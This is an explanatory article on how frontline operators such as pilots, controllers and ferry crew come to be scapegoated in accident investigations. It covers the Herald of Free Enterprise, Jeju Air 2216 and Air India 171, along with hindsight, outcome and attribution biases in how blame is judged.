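# Scapegoating of frontline operators in accident investigations

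## What it means to scapegoat an operator

Scapegoating a frontline operator means blaming them for an accident more than their part in it warrants. A frontline operator is the person who was directly controlling or monitoring the system when it failed, such as a pilot, nurse, train driver or air traffic controller. Safety researchers place these people at the "sharp end" of a hazardous system. At the "blunt end" are the people who design, fund, manage and regulate it, who may be far away or long retired when the accident happens. People at both ends can contribute to the same accident, and those who speak of scapegoating complain that the operators take the blame for both groups.

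The complaint that an operator was scapegoated is easy to make but fairly hard to check, because the operator usually did make a mistake. Checking it requires distinguishing cause, responsibility, blame and legal liability, which people conflate in everyday speech.

### Cause, responsibility, blame and liability

On the evening of 1 February 1991, Robin Lee Wascher, a controller in the tower at Los Angeles International Airport, told the crew of a small commuter plane to wait on a runway. She then had to track down a second aircraft that was on the wrong radio frequency, hold a third short of the runway and hand a fourth to another controller. She forgot the commuter plane and cleared a Boeing 737 to land on the same runway, and the collision killed 35 people.

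A cause, in the ordinary sense, is anything without which the accident would not have happened. Calling something a cause does not in itself imply blame, since even fog can be one. Wascher's landing clearance was one cause among several. The aviation writer Kyra Dempsey, who retells the case in Asterisk, lists others found by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The ground radar display at Wascher's station was out of service. Lights on a new terminal blocked her view of the spot where the plane stood. The commuter airline's pilots kept most of their lights off until they had clearance to take off.

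Responsibility is a duty that someone holds before the accident and has to answer for afterwards. Wascher was responsible for keeping aircraft apart on that runway, while someone else was responsible for maintaining the radar. Blame is the further judgement that a person failed in a duty without a good excuse and deserves censure. Wascher's colleagues told reporters that the same thing could have happened to any of them, which is a way of accepting that she caused the collision and was responsible for the runway while denying that she deserved blame.

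Legal liability is what a court will enforce, as punishment or compensation, under its own rules of proof. Liability and blame can each exist without the other. An employer may have to pay for an employee's carelessness despite having done nothing wrong, and a newspaper may condemn someone whom no prosecutor charges. Nobody prosecuted Wascher, and she declined her employer's offer to let her return to the tower.

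Much unfair blame starts when someone proves that the operator caused the accident and concludes from this alone that the operator deserves censure. Whether they deserve it also depends on what they had a duty to do, what they could have known, and whether they had an excuse.

### The organizational scapegoat

The word scapegoat has two familiar senses. In the older one, a community rids itself of its faults by transferring them to a human or animal victim. In the other, an innocent person is punished for someone else's act. The sociologist Maurizio Catino adds a third, the organizational scapegoat, whom he defines as "the subject who pays for faults that also pertain to others".

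Catino's scapegoat must be at least partly at fault, because blaming someone who had nothing to do with the accident would convince nobody. The accusers make a scapegoat of this person by exaggerating a real fault and playing down the setting in which it occurred and the part that others played. Catino's main example is the captain of the Costa Concordia, the cruise ship that struck a rock off Italy in 2012, and Catino grants that the captain played an important part in the wreck. Proof that an operator made a mistake therefore does not refute a charge of scapegoating, and the operator may still be at fault even if managers were too.

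The definition raises two difficulties. The first is judging whether blame was exaggerated, which requires some idea of how much was deserved. Without the requirement of exaggeration, nearly everyone who ever took blame at work would count as a scapegoat, because almost any fault inside an organization is partly someone else's. The second difficulty is motive. Catino treats the definition of scapegoating as inseparable from its explanation, which is that organizations use it to escape sanctions, costs and stigma. But disproportionate blame can also come from haste, or from a narrow method applied in good faith. It is safer to establish whether the blame was disproportionate before asking who gained from it.

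### Comparing blame with control, knowledge and authority

A usable test of responsibility has three parts: control, knowledge and authority. Control means that the person could have prevented or limited the accident by acting differently at the time, with the equipment they had. Knowledge means what they knew of the danger or could reasonably have found out. Both are old conditions of responsibility; Aristotle excused some acts that people did under compulsion or in ignorance. Authority is the power to change the arrangements by giving an order, spending money or stopping the work. The test must include it because organizations separate it from the other two. A night nurse may know that two drug vials look alike but have no say over which vials the hospital buys, and the manager who buys them may never hear about the problem.

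The test is to compare a person's share of the blame with their share of control, knowledge and authority. A person whose share of the blame is clearly larger is a scapegoat, whether or not they are guilty. If the two shares roughly match, the blame may be harsh but it is not scapegoating. The same test applies to managers, whom an angry public can also blame beyond their share.

None of this can be measured precisely, so the test supports rough rankings at best. All three parts must also be applied together. The operator nearly always had the last chance to prevent the accident, so anyone who counts only control at the final moment will find the operator at fault almost every time. The word "share" can also mislead. If a driver runs a red light in a car that a mechanic knowingly sent out with bad brakes, both may deserve full censure, because the guilt of one does not reduce the guilt of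 the other. The test can show that blame was badly divided between people, but not whether there was too much or too little of it in total.

Anyone measuring blame also has to choose where to look for it, because it may fall on different people in a report's findings, the headlines, the dismissals and the criminal charges. This happens partly because different bodies investigate the same event for different purposes.

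### Five kinds of inquiry

| Inquiry | Who runs it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety investigation | A specialist government agency | Finding out what happened in order to prevent a repeat |
| Company inquiry | The employer, or lawyers and consultants it hires | Repairing its own operation, deciding on discipline, preparing for claims |
| Criminal case | Police and prosecutors, then a court | Deciding whether a particular defendant committed a crime, and the punishment |
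| Civil suit | Injured or bereaved people, who bring a claim before a court | Deciding who must pay compensation |
| Political inquiry | A judge, commission or committee that a government or legislature appoints | Giving the public an account and recommending changes in law or policy |

Real proceedings do not always fit these categories, and some countries add others, such as the coroner's inquest in England, where a jury may decide how the victims died. The same witness may have to give evidence in several proceedings. A controller who tells the safety investigator "I forgot" is helping to prevent another collision, but may also be giving the prosecutor evidence for a criminal case.

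Aviation has a well-known rule to deal with this. In April 1951, the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, adopted Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international flying, according to ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2010). Standard 3.1 of the annex makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an investigation. The text, reproduced in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022), continues: "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability". ICAO's fact sheet *Accident Investigation* explains that the convention requires the state where a foreign aircraft has a serious accident to open an inquiry. The states that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may take part. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions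 in Annex 13* adds that a state that lost many citizens may send an expert to visit the scene and see the factual information.

The rule has a practical purpose, which Dempsey illustrates with an Air Canada Boeing 767 that ran out of fuel in 1983 and glided down onto a drag strip in Manitoba. At the time, Canada gave such cases to a judge who could recommend prosecution. The captain had broken the rules by taking off without working fuel gauges. He told the inquiry that a technician had passed on a clearance from the airline's maintenance centre. Everyone else present denied this, and the centre had no power to clear the flight. Dempsey suspects that the captain had failed to check and that he, or his lawyers, was afraid to admit it. Her inference is plausible, but the inquiry never established why he took off.

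Annex 13 binds only the safety investigators. It does not stop an employer from dismissing a pilot, or anyone else from using a published report to assign blame. Dempsey notes that US law goes further by making the NTSB's findings inadmissible as evidence of liability. Annex 13 also covers only aircraft. When a British ferry capsized in 1987, one judge had to find the causes, name those at fault and decide whether the ship's officers should keep their certificates.

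### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On the night of 6 March 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in Belgium for Dover with its bow doors open. The sea poured onto the car deck and the ship capsized within minutes of leaving harbour. The Independent's *When Tragedy Strikes, Who Is to Blame?* puts the death toll at 193; other counts are as low as 187. The P&O group had just bought the ferry's owner, Townsend Thoresen, and soon renamed it P&O European Ferries. The transport minister ordered a formal investigation under Mr Justice Sheen, who reported in July.

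The assistant bosun, Mark Stanley, was responsible for closing the doors. He had finished his cleaning duties, gone to his cabin and slept through the loudspeaker call to stations. The bosun, the last man to leave the car deck, did not close the doors because he had never thought of it as his job. The chief officer, Leslie Sabel, had to make sure that someone closed them. He believed he saw Stanley coming and went up to the bridge, where the company's orders also required him to be at departure. The captain, David Lewry, could not see the doors from the bridge. Under standing orders, he was to assume that the ship was ready for sea unless somebody reported a problem, and nobody did.

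A lamp on the bridge would have shown the Herald's captain that the doors were open. In 1985 the captain of a sister ship had asked the company for such an indicator, and managers ashore passed his memorandum around with jokes written on it. One wondered whether the bridge needed a light to show that the man on the doors was awake and sober. In 1983 the assistant bosun on another of the company's ships had slept through the departure, and the ship sailed with its doors open. Sheen counted at least five such sailings before the disaster. The company fitted lamps to the Herald's sister ships within days of the disaster.

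The test gives very different results for the people involved. Stanley had almost no authority but a great deal of control, since he could have prevented the accident by working the door controls. He was asleep and did not know of the danger as it arose, though his absence was itself a breach of duty. Lewry had the authority to hold the ship at the berth. He had no instrument to show him that the doors were open, but he could have insisted on a spoken report. The managers ashore had no control that night, but they had the authority to buy the lamp, and several had read the request for it. They therefore had much of the knowledge and nearly all of the power needed to remove the weakness, which gives them a large share of the responsibility, arguably the largest. The crew still bear some responsibility, because a lamp would only have reported the open doors, and closing them was a simple task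 that three men on board each left to someone else.

Sheen's words fit this division quite well. He named Lewry, Sabel and Stanley as at fault, and he found that a "disease of sloppiness" ran through the company from top to bottom. Readers could still come away with opposite impressions, because the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Blames ‘Sloppiness’ in Ferry Wreck* named the three crew members before the owners, while the same paper's *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line’s ‘Sloppiness’* began with management's fault.

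Sheen suspended Lewry's certificate for one year and Sabel's for two. The managers had no such certificates to lose, and he could only make the company pay part of the inquiry's costs. The crew were not scapegoats judging by what Sheen wrote, but the damage to the two officers' careers brought them closer to being scapegoats.

In April 1987, according to NZPA-AAP's *Charging of ferry master advised*, a Belgian maritime police commissioner wanted to charge Lewry, Sabel and an unnamed seaman with negligence. In England the Director of Public Prosecutions at first brought no charges. That autumn, according to Spooner's (1995) paper on the victims' families' association, a coroner's jury returned verdicts of unlawful killing on 187 of the dead. The director then ordered a police investigation, and in June 1989 he charged the company and seven people, from Stanley up to company directors, with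 manslaughter. The company argued that only a human being could commit manslaughter, but it lost that argument in July 1990.

The trial collapsed that October after 27 days. The prosecution had to show that the risk of sailing with open doors was "obvious", and the judge, Sir Michael Turner, found that it had not. "It was not obvious to any of these people until it happened to them," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*. Lewry's lawyer similarly said that the company's procedure had proved safe on 60,000 crossings. This is hard to reconcile with the sailings that Sheen had counted, but the two judges were answering different questions. Sheen asked whether the company had run its ships properly, and Turner asked whether the evidence could prove a crime against each defendant. The company had further protection because, as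 the shipping insurer Steamship Mutual explains, a prosecutor had to find one person whom the court could treat as the company's "directing mind", which was very difficult in a large firm with complex management.

Turner directed the jury to clear the company and five of the seven individuals, including Lewry. Sabel and Stanley, the two men with the most direct duty to see the doors closed, were then the only defendants, until the prosecution dropped the charges against them too. Labour's transport spokesman, John Prescott, called for a change in the law so that companies could face prosecution, according to Learning on Screen's record of a radio report from that day, *Herald of Free Enterprise trial collapses* (1990). Bennetto reported in The Independent that the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, proposed a new offence of "corporate killing" in 1996 and gave the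 Herald as one of its examples.

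## How the first public account of an accident is formed

People form an opinion about an accident mostly from what officials, companies and unnamed sources tell reporters in the first weeks. A final safety report often takes more than a year, and by then its readers usually have a culprit in mind. The court case over the Herald of Free Enterprise took even longer, ending more than three years after the ship capsized.

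### Who holds the evidence and who may speak

After an air crash, the safety agency takes charge of the wreckage and the flight recorders, which store cockpit sound and flight data such as speed and switch positions. From then on, almost nobody outside the investigation can check a claim about what the crew did. US law forbids the NTSB to release cockpit audio, though the agency normally publishes a transcript of the relevant parts when it opens its evidence files. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) told the country's Supreme Court in July 2026 that Indian law bans releasing the audio to the public (Saxena, 2026, *SC Told*). The bureau argued that witnesses would become guarded if they expected their statements to surface in litigation. The secrecy protects pilots, but it also means that few people can contradict the first person to describe a recording.

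Operators can rarely contradict a false account of an accident. If the pilots died, their only testimony is the cockpit recording, which their relatives cannot hear. If an operator survives, the employer often suspends them and handles all contact with the press. Lawyers also advise silence, in case of a prosecution or a civil suit. Investigators interview survivors, but the interviews may stay confidential for months. Airlines, manufacturers and ministries face legal risks too, but they have press offices and can choose which facts to mention.

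### What a preliminary report contains

Annex 13 calls for a preliminary report within 30 days. The report usually covers the history of the flight, the damage, the weather, the crew's experience, the first readings from the recorders and the tests still to be done. Investigators leave the cause for the final report, but they still choose which facts to include, and readers easily mistake a lone fact about the crew for an explanation.

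Reporters then choose which facts to emphasize. On 6 September 2026 a Boeing 767 carrying Amazon packages ran off the end of a runway in Miami and hit a van, killing five people. The NTSB's preliminary report contained damaging facts about both the crew and the control tower. The captain crossed the start of the runway at more than 200 mph and touched down about 3,750 feet along it, while the first officer repeatedly warned that they were too fast. The controller had not given them the wind information that federal rules required. WHDH's headline, *Federal report says pilots weren't warned about wind*, pointed to the controller, while dpa-AFX's, *NTSB Finds Amazon Cargo Plane Touched Down 3,750 Feet Into Miami Runway* (2026), pointed to the crew. Both articles later mentioned the other failing and said there was no official cause, but someone who saw only one headline would have missed this.

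Leaks are harder to weigh because the public cannot check them against the source. Someone who has heard a recording or read a draft anonymously describes part of it to a reporter. The investigators, who have to keep the evidence secret, will not supply the rest. A leak may quote a cockpit remark accurately but omit the alarm that sounded just before it.

### The NTSB's party system

Some of the people who see the evidence early work for companies with a stake in the result. The NTSB has only about 400 employees and cannot keep specialists on every aircraft and engine, so it appoints "parties" to an investigation: manufacturers, airlines, unions and other bodies that are connected with the accident and can lend experts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, is always a party to an air accident investigation. The experts join working groups led by an NTSB employee and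 help collect and check facts. Their organizations may later submit proposed findings, but the NTSB does its own analysis and its board decides the probable cause. The agency does not accept lawyers, insurers or claimants' representatives as parties, so the injured and the bereaved are not represented among them.

The main argument for the system is that it gives investigators access to expertise. The engineers who designed a fuel system know how it can fail and what each recorded signal means, and an outsider might need months to learn this. Such a delay is dangerous when other aircraft with the same defect are still flying. The parties also have a reason to catch each other's mistakes, because their interests conflict: a manufacturer may prefer a finding of pilot error, and a pilots' union may prefer a finding of bad design.

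The argument against the NTSB's party system is that company experts who assist an inquiry can also steer it in their employer's favour. They can do this without lying, by suggesting one test before another or not mentioning an old fault report. Their employer may also face lawsuits over the accident, and it learns the facts long before the claimants do. In a review that the NTSB commissioned in the late 1990s, the RAND Corporation warned of these conflicts of interest and recommended that the agency use more independent experts. Rivalry between the parties does little to protect an operator who has no union to take part.

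Parties also must not discuss the investigation in public. In June 2024 the NTSB punished Boeing for giving reporters unpublished details about a panel that blew out of a 737 MAX that January, and its own views on the cause. Boeing remained a party but lost access to the information investigators were producing.

### Jeju Air 2216

On 29 December 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 arriving from Bangkok landed at Muan, South Korea, with its wheels up. It slid off the runway into a concrete structure, killing 179 of the 181 people on board, including the pilots. The two survivors were cabin crew.

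*Пассажирский самолет столкнулся с птицами при посадке*, published by Мой ГОРОД, a local news site in Kazakhstan, gives a timeline of the accident. At 8:58:11 the pilots discussed a flock of birds below them. Seconds later they broke off the landing, and the aircraft hit birds as it climbed away. Both engines kept running but vibrated, and flames and thick black smoke came from the right one. At 8:58:45 the pilots shut down the left engine. The recorders stopped five seconds later, so they did not record the last four minutes before the aircraft hit the structure at 9:02:57.

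In July 2025 South Korea's accident investigation board told the bereaved families that the crew had shut down the left engine, which was the less damaged one. The board had also planned to tell the press, but it cancelled the announcement when the families objected that it made an interim finding look like a conclusion. People who had attended the briefing told reporters anyway, so the public learned of the finding without the data behind it. Pilots' unions replied that both engines had contained bird remains and that nobody had shown the aircraft could have landed safely on the left one. They accused the board of scapegoating the crew.

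The evidence here points to crew action. If the board is right about the damage, the pilots shut down the better engine, which was a serious error whatever the reason for it. Both engines contained bird remains, but one could still have been in much better condition than the other. The unions' second objection is stronger, because the effect of the shutdown depends on how much thrust the left engine could still have given. How much blame the pilots deserve also depends on the time pressure they were under, since they shut down the engine 34 seconds after discussing the birds.

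The pilots had no control over the concrete structure beyond the runway, which held the localizer, a set of antennas that helps pilots line up for landing. Airports normally put such equipment on supports that break easily when an aircraft hits them. The engine shutdown may help explain the belly landing, but the concrete structure is part of the reason so few people survived it.

In August 2026 police sought the indictment of seven transport ministry officials (95.5 WSB, *South Korean police seek indictments of 7 transport ministry officials*, 2026), whom they suspected of preparing press statements that falsely claimed the localizer met the rules (Awani, *Kes tujuh pegawai dirujuk kepada pendakwa raya*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegation. If the police are right, officials misled the public about the airport when the pilots were dead and could not respond. Physical evidence was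 still emerging that October, when a new search of the mound under the localizer recovered 62.1 kg of aircraft wreckage (이, *제주항공 참사 로컬라이저 둔덕 재수색 완료...기체 잔해 62.1㎏ 수습*, 2026).

### Air India 171

On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 bound for London lost power seconds after leaving Ahmedabad and crashed into a medical college hostel. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's AAIB led the inquiry. Because the aircraft was made in the United States, the US NTSB also took part, with technical advisers from Boeing, the engine maker GE and the FAA.

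AAIB's *Preliminary Report* (2025) appeared a month later, with these approximate times from the flight recorder:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:08:39 | The aircraft leaves the ground |
| 08:08:42 | The two fuel switches move from "run" to "cutoff", one second apart |
| 08:08:47 | An emergency turbine begins to supply hydraulic power |
| 08:08:52 | The switch for engine 1 returns to "run" |
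| 08:08:56 | The switch for engine 2 returns to "run" |
| 08:09:05 | A pilot sends a Mayday call |
| 08:09:11 | The recording stops |

Investigators had recovered two hours of cockpit audio but described only one exchange from it. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. The investigators did not quote the exact words, give the time or identify the speakers, but they noted that the co-pilot was flying and the captain was monitoring.

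The published evidence points towards one of the pilots. A pilot has to lift each switch before moving it, and a fault that moved both within a second would be unusual. The question in the cockpit suggests that one pilot believed the other had moved them. None of this establishes who moved the switches or whether he meant to, and the investigators did not rule out a mechanical cause. In 2018 the FAA warned that the locking feature on similar switches could be disengaged on some Boeing aircraft. The inspections it suggested were voluntary, and Air India had not carried them out. But Air India had recorded no defect in this aircraft's fuel switches since 2023, and the AAIB recommended no action to other operators of the 787.

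Early coverage, such as Fortune's *Fuel to Air India jet engines was cut off moments before crash* (2025), noted that the AAIB had apportioned no blame, and the Ministry of Civil Aviation (2025) told parliament that the report contained no conclusion. But the summary in SKYbrary's *Preliminary Report, B788 (VT-ANB), vicinity Ahmedabad, India, 2025* goes further than the AAIB did, stating that the cockpit recording "confirms that action by one of the pilots" interrupted the fuel.

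Unnamed sources went further. The German aviation site aero.de, in *Indien* (2026), recounts claims that US investigators suspected the captain, Sumeet Sabharwal, of moving the switches deliberately. It also quotes the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, who said in July 2025 that he was very confident the fuel control unit had no mechanical problem. Bedford was well informed, but he had a stake in the question because his agency had certified the aircraft. In February 2026 the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera reported that the final report would blame one of the pilots for cutting off the fuel, according to Hindustan Times' *No abnormality found in fuel control switch of Boeing 787 fleet*.

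In October 2025, Sabharwal's father and the Federation of Indian Pilots asked the Supreme Court for an independent inquiry under a retired judge, as Rai explains in *Why AAIB won't release AI171 cockpit recordings as probe nears end*. Outlook India's *Air India Crash Probe 'At Fag End,' Centre Tells Supreme Court* reports that the father alleged AAIB officials had visited his home and implied that his son had cut off the fuel. The AAIB denied that it had interviewed relatives to establish guilt. The court had earlier told the father that his son was not to blame, according to NDTV's *Draft Report On June 2025 Air India Crash Due In October*, but this was more a consolation than a ruling on the evidence.

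In July 2026 the AAIB told the court that media stories blaming the pilots had made some witnesses "restrictive and non-responsive", according to The Indian Express' *Air India crash*. The bureau was arguing for secrecy at the time and did not say how many witnesses were affected, but the harm is plausible. It had also carried out a psychological autopsy, which reconstructs a dead person's state of mind from records and interviews. The Express Tribune's *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* (2026) notes that the filing did not identify the person. The autopsy shows that investigators considered a pilot's mental state relevant, but it is not a finding that he acted deliberately.

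At a hearing on 28 July, the government promised the court a draft report in a sealed cover by early October, according to The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026). The government also agreed that the pilots' federation could send material to the AAIB. This gave the federation a say, but a weaker one than Boeing's, whose advisers had been working with the investigators since the first week.

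The next day, IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026) reported that investigators had found nothing wrong with the crashed aircraft's switch. The New Indian Express' *Govt says Boeing found no fault in Dreamliner fuel switch* (2026) makes clear that the test concerned another 787, whose pilot reported a faulty switch after a flight from London to Bengaluru in February. Aero.de repeated IANS's mistake days later. Readers of the IANS or Aero.de article could easily have thought that officials had ruled out a mechanical fault and that only the pilots could be to blame.

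The federation's most specific objection concerns the emergency turbine, a small propeller that drops into the airstream when an aircraft loses its main power. Republic World's *Air India Flight AI171 Probe* describes a letter of 25 September in which the federation compared the AAIB's times with a flight simulator test. In the simulator, the turbine took 18 seconds after the loss of fuel to supply hydraulic power, but in the accident it took only four or five. If the real turbine also needs 18 seconds, something must have triggered it before the switches moved, perhaps an electrical failure. But a simulator may not reproduce the turbine's timing accurately, and the federation asked only for an explanation of the difference.

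The AAIB can cite a crew's error without scapegoating the crew. In October 2026 it published its final report on an Air India Express jet that had entered a runway in Goa while a Navy fighter was taking off. According to ETV Bharat's *AI Express Flight Crew's Lapse Probably Led To Runway Incursion* (2026), the bureau gave the crew's failure to follow instructions as a probable cause. It also criticized the ground controller for not insisting on a correct readback and recommended a review of the ambiguous phrase "expect backtrack", which the pilot had taken as permission to enter the runway.

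The October date for the Air India 171 report passed without publication. On 18 November the government told the Supreme Court that the investigation was in its final stage and asked for two to three more weeks, according to Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026). On 30 November the federation asked the AAIB to examine a January 2022 electrical fire on the same aircraft, but said it was not claiming that the fire had caused the crash, according to Business Standard's *Ahmedabad plane crash*. Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* reported that the government had still not set a date for the final report.

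## How knowing the outcome changes the judgement of the operator

Anyone who judges the Jeju Air crew knows that the aircraft crashed, but the pilots did not know it would when they shut down an engine. This makes it hard to apply the knowledge part of the responsibility test fairly. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how foreseeable an event was once they know it happened, and that they judge decisions more harshly when those decisions happen to end badly. People also tend to attribute what someone did to their character, even when the situation explains much of it.

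### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is judging an event more foreseeable than it was because one knows that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 with students in Israel. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a medical journal's reprint of the 1975 paper, describes the experiments. In the first, each student read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had occurred, and for three of those groups the sentence was false.

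Students who read no ending put the chance of a British victory at 34 per cent on average, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57 per cent. False endings also raised the estimates. The average for a Gurkha victory rose from 21 to 38 per cent among students who believed it had happened. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events and several groups of students. The reported outcome seemed more likely in all of them, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The odds roughly doubled, and they rose most for outcomes that had seemed unlikely beforehand. Accidents nearly always seem unlikely beforehand, although none of Fischhoff's outcomes was nearly as improbable as an air crash.

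The ending also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the account of the war was about how British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.28 among those who read no ending and 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. In the same way, a warning light or a remark in a cockpit can seem more important after an accident, although the operator encountered it among dozens of other signals that turned out not to matter.

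Fischhoff then asked 80 students to ignore the ending and answer as they would have without it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high. In a third experiment, students who knew an ending guessed the answers of other students who did not, and overestimated them by 8.7 points. An investigator faces much the same task when deciding what a pilot should have expected.

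The third experiment also answers the objection to the first that it can be reasonable to change an estimate after learning the outcome. An engine failure, for example, is evidence that the engine was in poor condition. Fischhoff accepted that such learning might partly explain his first result. In the third experiment, however, the students were judging what other people had thought without knowing the ending, and nothing the students learned from the ending could have changed that.

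Later attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two failures and one success. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found the bias, while Seda and colleagues (2025) concluded that the original result had low replicability. The wider literature is more favourable. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) pooled 95 studies of hindsight bias and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. The bias is therefore fairly well established but modest, and on its own it would seldom make a sensible decision look outrageous.

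### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is judging a decision more harshly because it turned out badly. It can occur even when the judge knows exactly how likely the bad result was, so it does not depend on hindsight bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, separated the two biases by telling participants the odds. In one case, a bypass operation would relieve a 55-year-old man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. In one version the operation succeeded, and in the other the man died.

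Twenty undergraduates rated the quality of thinking behind this and other medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). The physician's decision scored 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the decision succeeded. Almost half of the paired ratings were equal, but each student saw both versions, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

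*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a larger replication, removed this problem by showing each of its 692 online participants only successes or only failures. The gap was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original, although the change of design makes the figures hard to compare directly. The bias appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count. The new design is also closer to real life, since an investigator sees only the outcome that occurred.

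Outcomes are sometimes relevant to judging a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that someone who knows only that a space shuttle was lost may reasonably suspect a bad decision. But it is a mistake to keep counting the loss against the decision maker after learning everything they knew at the time. There is also a case for punishing people more when they cause more harm, because severe harm can be a clue to negligence and a simple rule may deter others. This may justify a heavier penalty for a careless operator, but it cannot show that the operator was careless.

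The bias also affects people who judge members of their own profession. Baron and Hershey describe a 1981 study in which Mitchell and Kalb asked nurses about mistakes by other nurses, such as leaving a bed rail down. The nurses held a colleague more responsible if the patient fell out of bed than if nothing happened.

The best evidence about experts comes from anaesthesia. In 1985 American anaesthesiologists began collecting insurance claims to learn what was injuring patients, and they had colleagues judge whether the care in each case had been adequate. According to APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, the project's leaders then examined whether this method introduced bias.

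Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. They wrote a second version of each, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or vice versa. They divided the cases at random into two sets and sent them to 112 practising anaesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study. The reviewers could rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

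Changing the injury from temporary to permanent cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points. In 15 of the 21 pairs, reviewers were significantly more critical of the care when the injury was worse. These are large shifts for specialists judging routine matters in their own field. The study cannot separate hindsight bias from outcome bias, because the reviewers had to estimate for themselves how likely a permanent injury had been, but either bias would lead to a harsher judgement of the anaesthesiologist.

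Knowing the outcome influences some groups of professionals less. In a survey of about 330 community physicians on malpractice cases, changing what happened to the patient had little effect on whether they thought a referral to a specialist was necessary, while changing the patient's symptoms had a large effect. This may be because asking whether a patient should have seen a specialist leaves less room for a general impression than asking whether the care was appropriate. If so, investigators could reduce the bias by asking about specific decisions rather than the operator's overall performance.

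### Explaining conduct by the person

Neither bias alone leads people to conclude that the operator was lazy or incompetent. Psychologists attribute that conclusion to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's conduct too much by their character and too little by their circumstances. In safety work, according to *Typical Biases and Their Significance in Safety Management Approaches*, people put someone else's mistake down to indifference or lack of ability when working conditions were the better explanation. They are more generous about their own mistakes.

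Edward Jones and Victor Harris published the standard experiment in 1967. American students read a short essay for or against Fidel Castro's rule in Cuba and estimated the writer's true opinion on a scale from 10 (hostile) to 70 (favourable). Students who believed the writer had chosen a side freely rated writers of pro-Castro essays at about 60 and writers of anti-Castro essays at about 17. Other students learned that the writer had been told which side to take, which made the essay very weak evidence of opinion, but they still rated the two groups at about 44 and 23. The gap was half as large, so the students took the situation into account, but not nearly enough.

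Judging the writer of an essay about Cuba is very different from judging a control room operator, and later work has narrowed the claim. In 2006 Bertram Malle pooled 173 studies that compared how people explain their own conduct with how they explain other people's, and found almost no difference on average. The expected difference did appear for negative events, which include accidents.

In *People or systems?*, Holden (2009) applied this psychology to accident investigation. He asked why managers and investigators still concentrate on the person when safety students now learn that accidents have many interacting causes. He argued that blaming people is both a basic psychological tendency and an established habit in industries such as aviation and health care, so training in systems theory does not remove it.

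Holden described several ways in which the tendency to blame the operator can mislead a competent and well-meaning investigator. An investigator who sees an accident as a chain of events may settle on a human action as the single immediate cause, and then ask only what caused that action. This approach fails if the accident happened because several independent events coincided. Human action is also conspicuous, especially in retrospect, so an investigator with a limited budget may spend it studying that action and never examine design or staffing decisions. When an operator did take a risk, the investigator may be tempted to attribute it to a trait such as carelessness and not ask why the work made the risk attractive.

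This account of how the bias would operate is plausible, but Holden did not measure the bias in working investigators. A report that concentrates on the pilot may reflect the bias or may be accurate. Trained investigators can overcome the bias, since Holloway and Johnson found that NTSB reports cited organizational factors more often than simple human errors.

### How supervisors and workers explain the same accident

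Studies of real workplace accidents show how much the explanation depends on who gives it. *Defensive attribution hypothesis and serious occupational accidents* (1992) covered 99 serious accidents in southern Finland and drew on interviews with 73 victims, 65 of their coworkers and 71 foremen. The victims tended to blame external factors, while the foremen and coworkers tended to blame something about the victim.

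Self-interest could explain the foremen's answers, since a foreman who blames the machinery or the schedule may be criticizing his own arrangements. It explains the coworkers' answers less well. The researchers hypothesized that people interpret accidents defensively. A worker who believes the victim was careless can feel safe by being careful, but a worker who blames the machine still has to use it. In another study, *A Study on Gravity Perception, Causal Attributions and Risk Perception*, 38 manual workers attributed their colleagues' accidents mainly to bad luck or the victim's own errors.

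The victims were not necessarily right. They had the strongest reason to look for an external cause, and two groups of witnesses disagreed with them. The researchers compared the explanations with each other, not with an independent finding of what caused each accident, so the interviews show that at least one side was biased but not which one.

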